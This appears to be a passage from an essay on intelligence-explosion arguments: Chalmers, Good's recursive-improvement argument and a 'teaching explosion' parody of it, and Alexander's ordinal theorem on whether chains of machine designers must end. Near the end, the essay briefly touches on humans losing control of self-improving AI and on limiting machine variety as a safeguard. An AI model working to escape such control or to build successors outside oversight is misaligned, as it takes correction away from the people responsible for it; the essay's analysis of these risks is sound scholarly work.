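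Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, had argued that rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which would be AI+ at best. This treats IQ points as equal steps far beyond the range of any test, but he seems right that the process is slow.

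Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher suggested to him. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, and so on until there was a "teaching explosion". The parody follows the same steps as Good's argument, and both use only rankings. The parody's argument is doubtful because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains can learn only a limited amount. Designing machines may be different, but defenders of Good's argument have to show that it is.

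METR's estimate that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic gives them some support. But Thorstad allows for temporary acceleration, and one doubling of the pace is weak evidence about dozens of future generations.

### Must a chain of designers end?

Alexander argues against an intelligence explosion using order alone. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and makes sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. By his theorem about cases where one agent knows another's code and truthfulness, each new machine would then have a lower ordinal level than its designer. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the chain of machines must end.

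One can conclude that such a chain must end without accepting the levels as a measure of intelligence. But the theorem doesn't limit the chain's length. A machine at level ω could create one at level 1,000,000, after which about a million more generations could follow, and Chalmers's argument might need only a hundred.

The premise that a designer knows its creation's code fails if two machines each write part of a third and keep their parts secret. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares this to the biological principle that no line of descent can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. But if a single machine created both parents and could work out their child's code and truthfulness, the child's level would still be lower than that machine's. Alexander suggests that people worried about losing control of AI might therefore limit the variety of machines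 they build.

The assumption about truthfulness is weaker still. A truthful machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same level, and this copying can continue endlessly. The theorem doesn't apply because, by a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, such a machine can't also know that it is truthful. The developers of today's language models have full access to the models' code, but they don't know that everything the models state is true, and often know that some of it is false. A future machine that trained its successor in the same way would be in the same position.

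Alexander also assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. He points out that a designer would only need to reason about its creation's code, not run it, so the computation a simulation would need is no objection to the theorem. But that computation does affect what the theorem means in practice. The programmers of Deep Blue knew its code, so in this idealised sense they knew every move it would make, yet none of them could have beaten Garry Kasparov. Alexander accepts that a creation with a lower level could be faster and better at solving problems than its designer. Good's argument is about those abilities, so a chain of machines could keep improving at them even while its ordinal levels fell.
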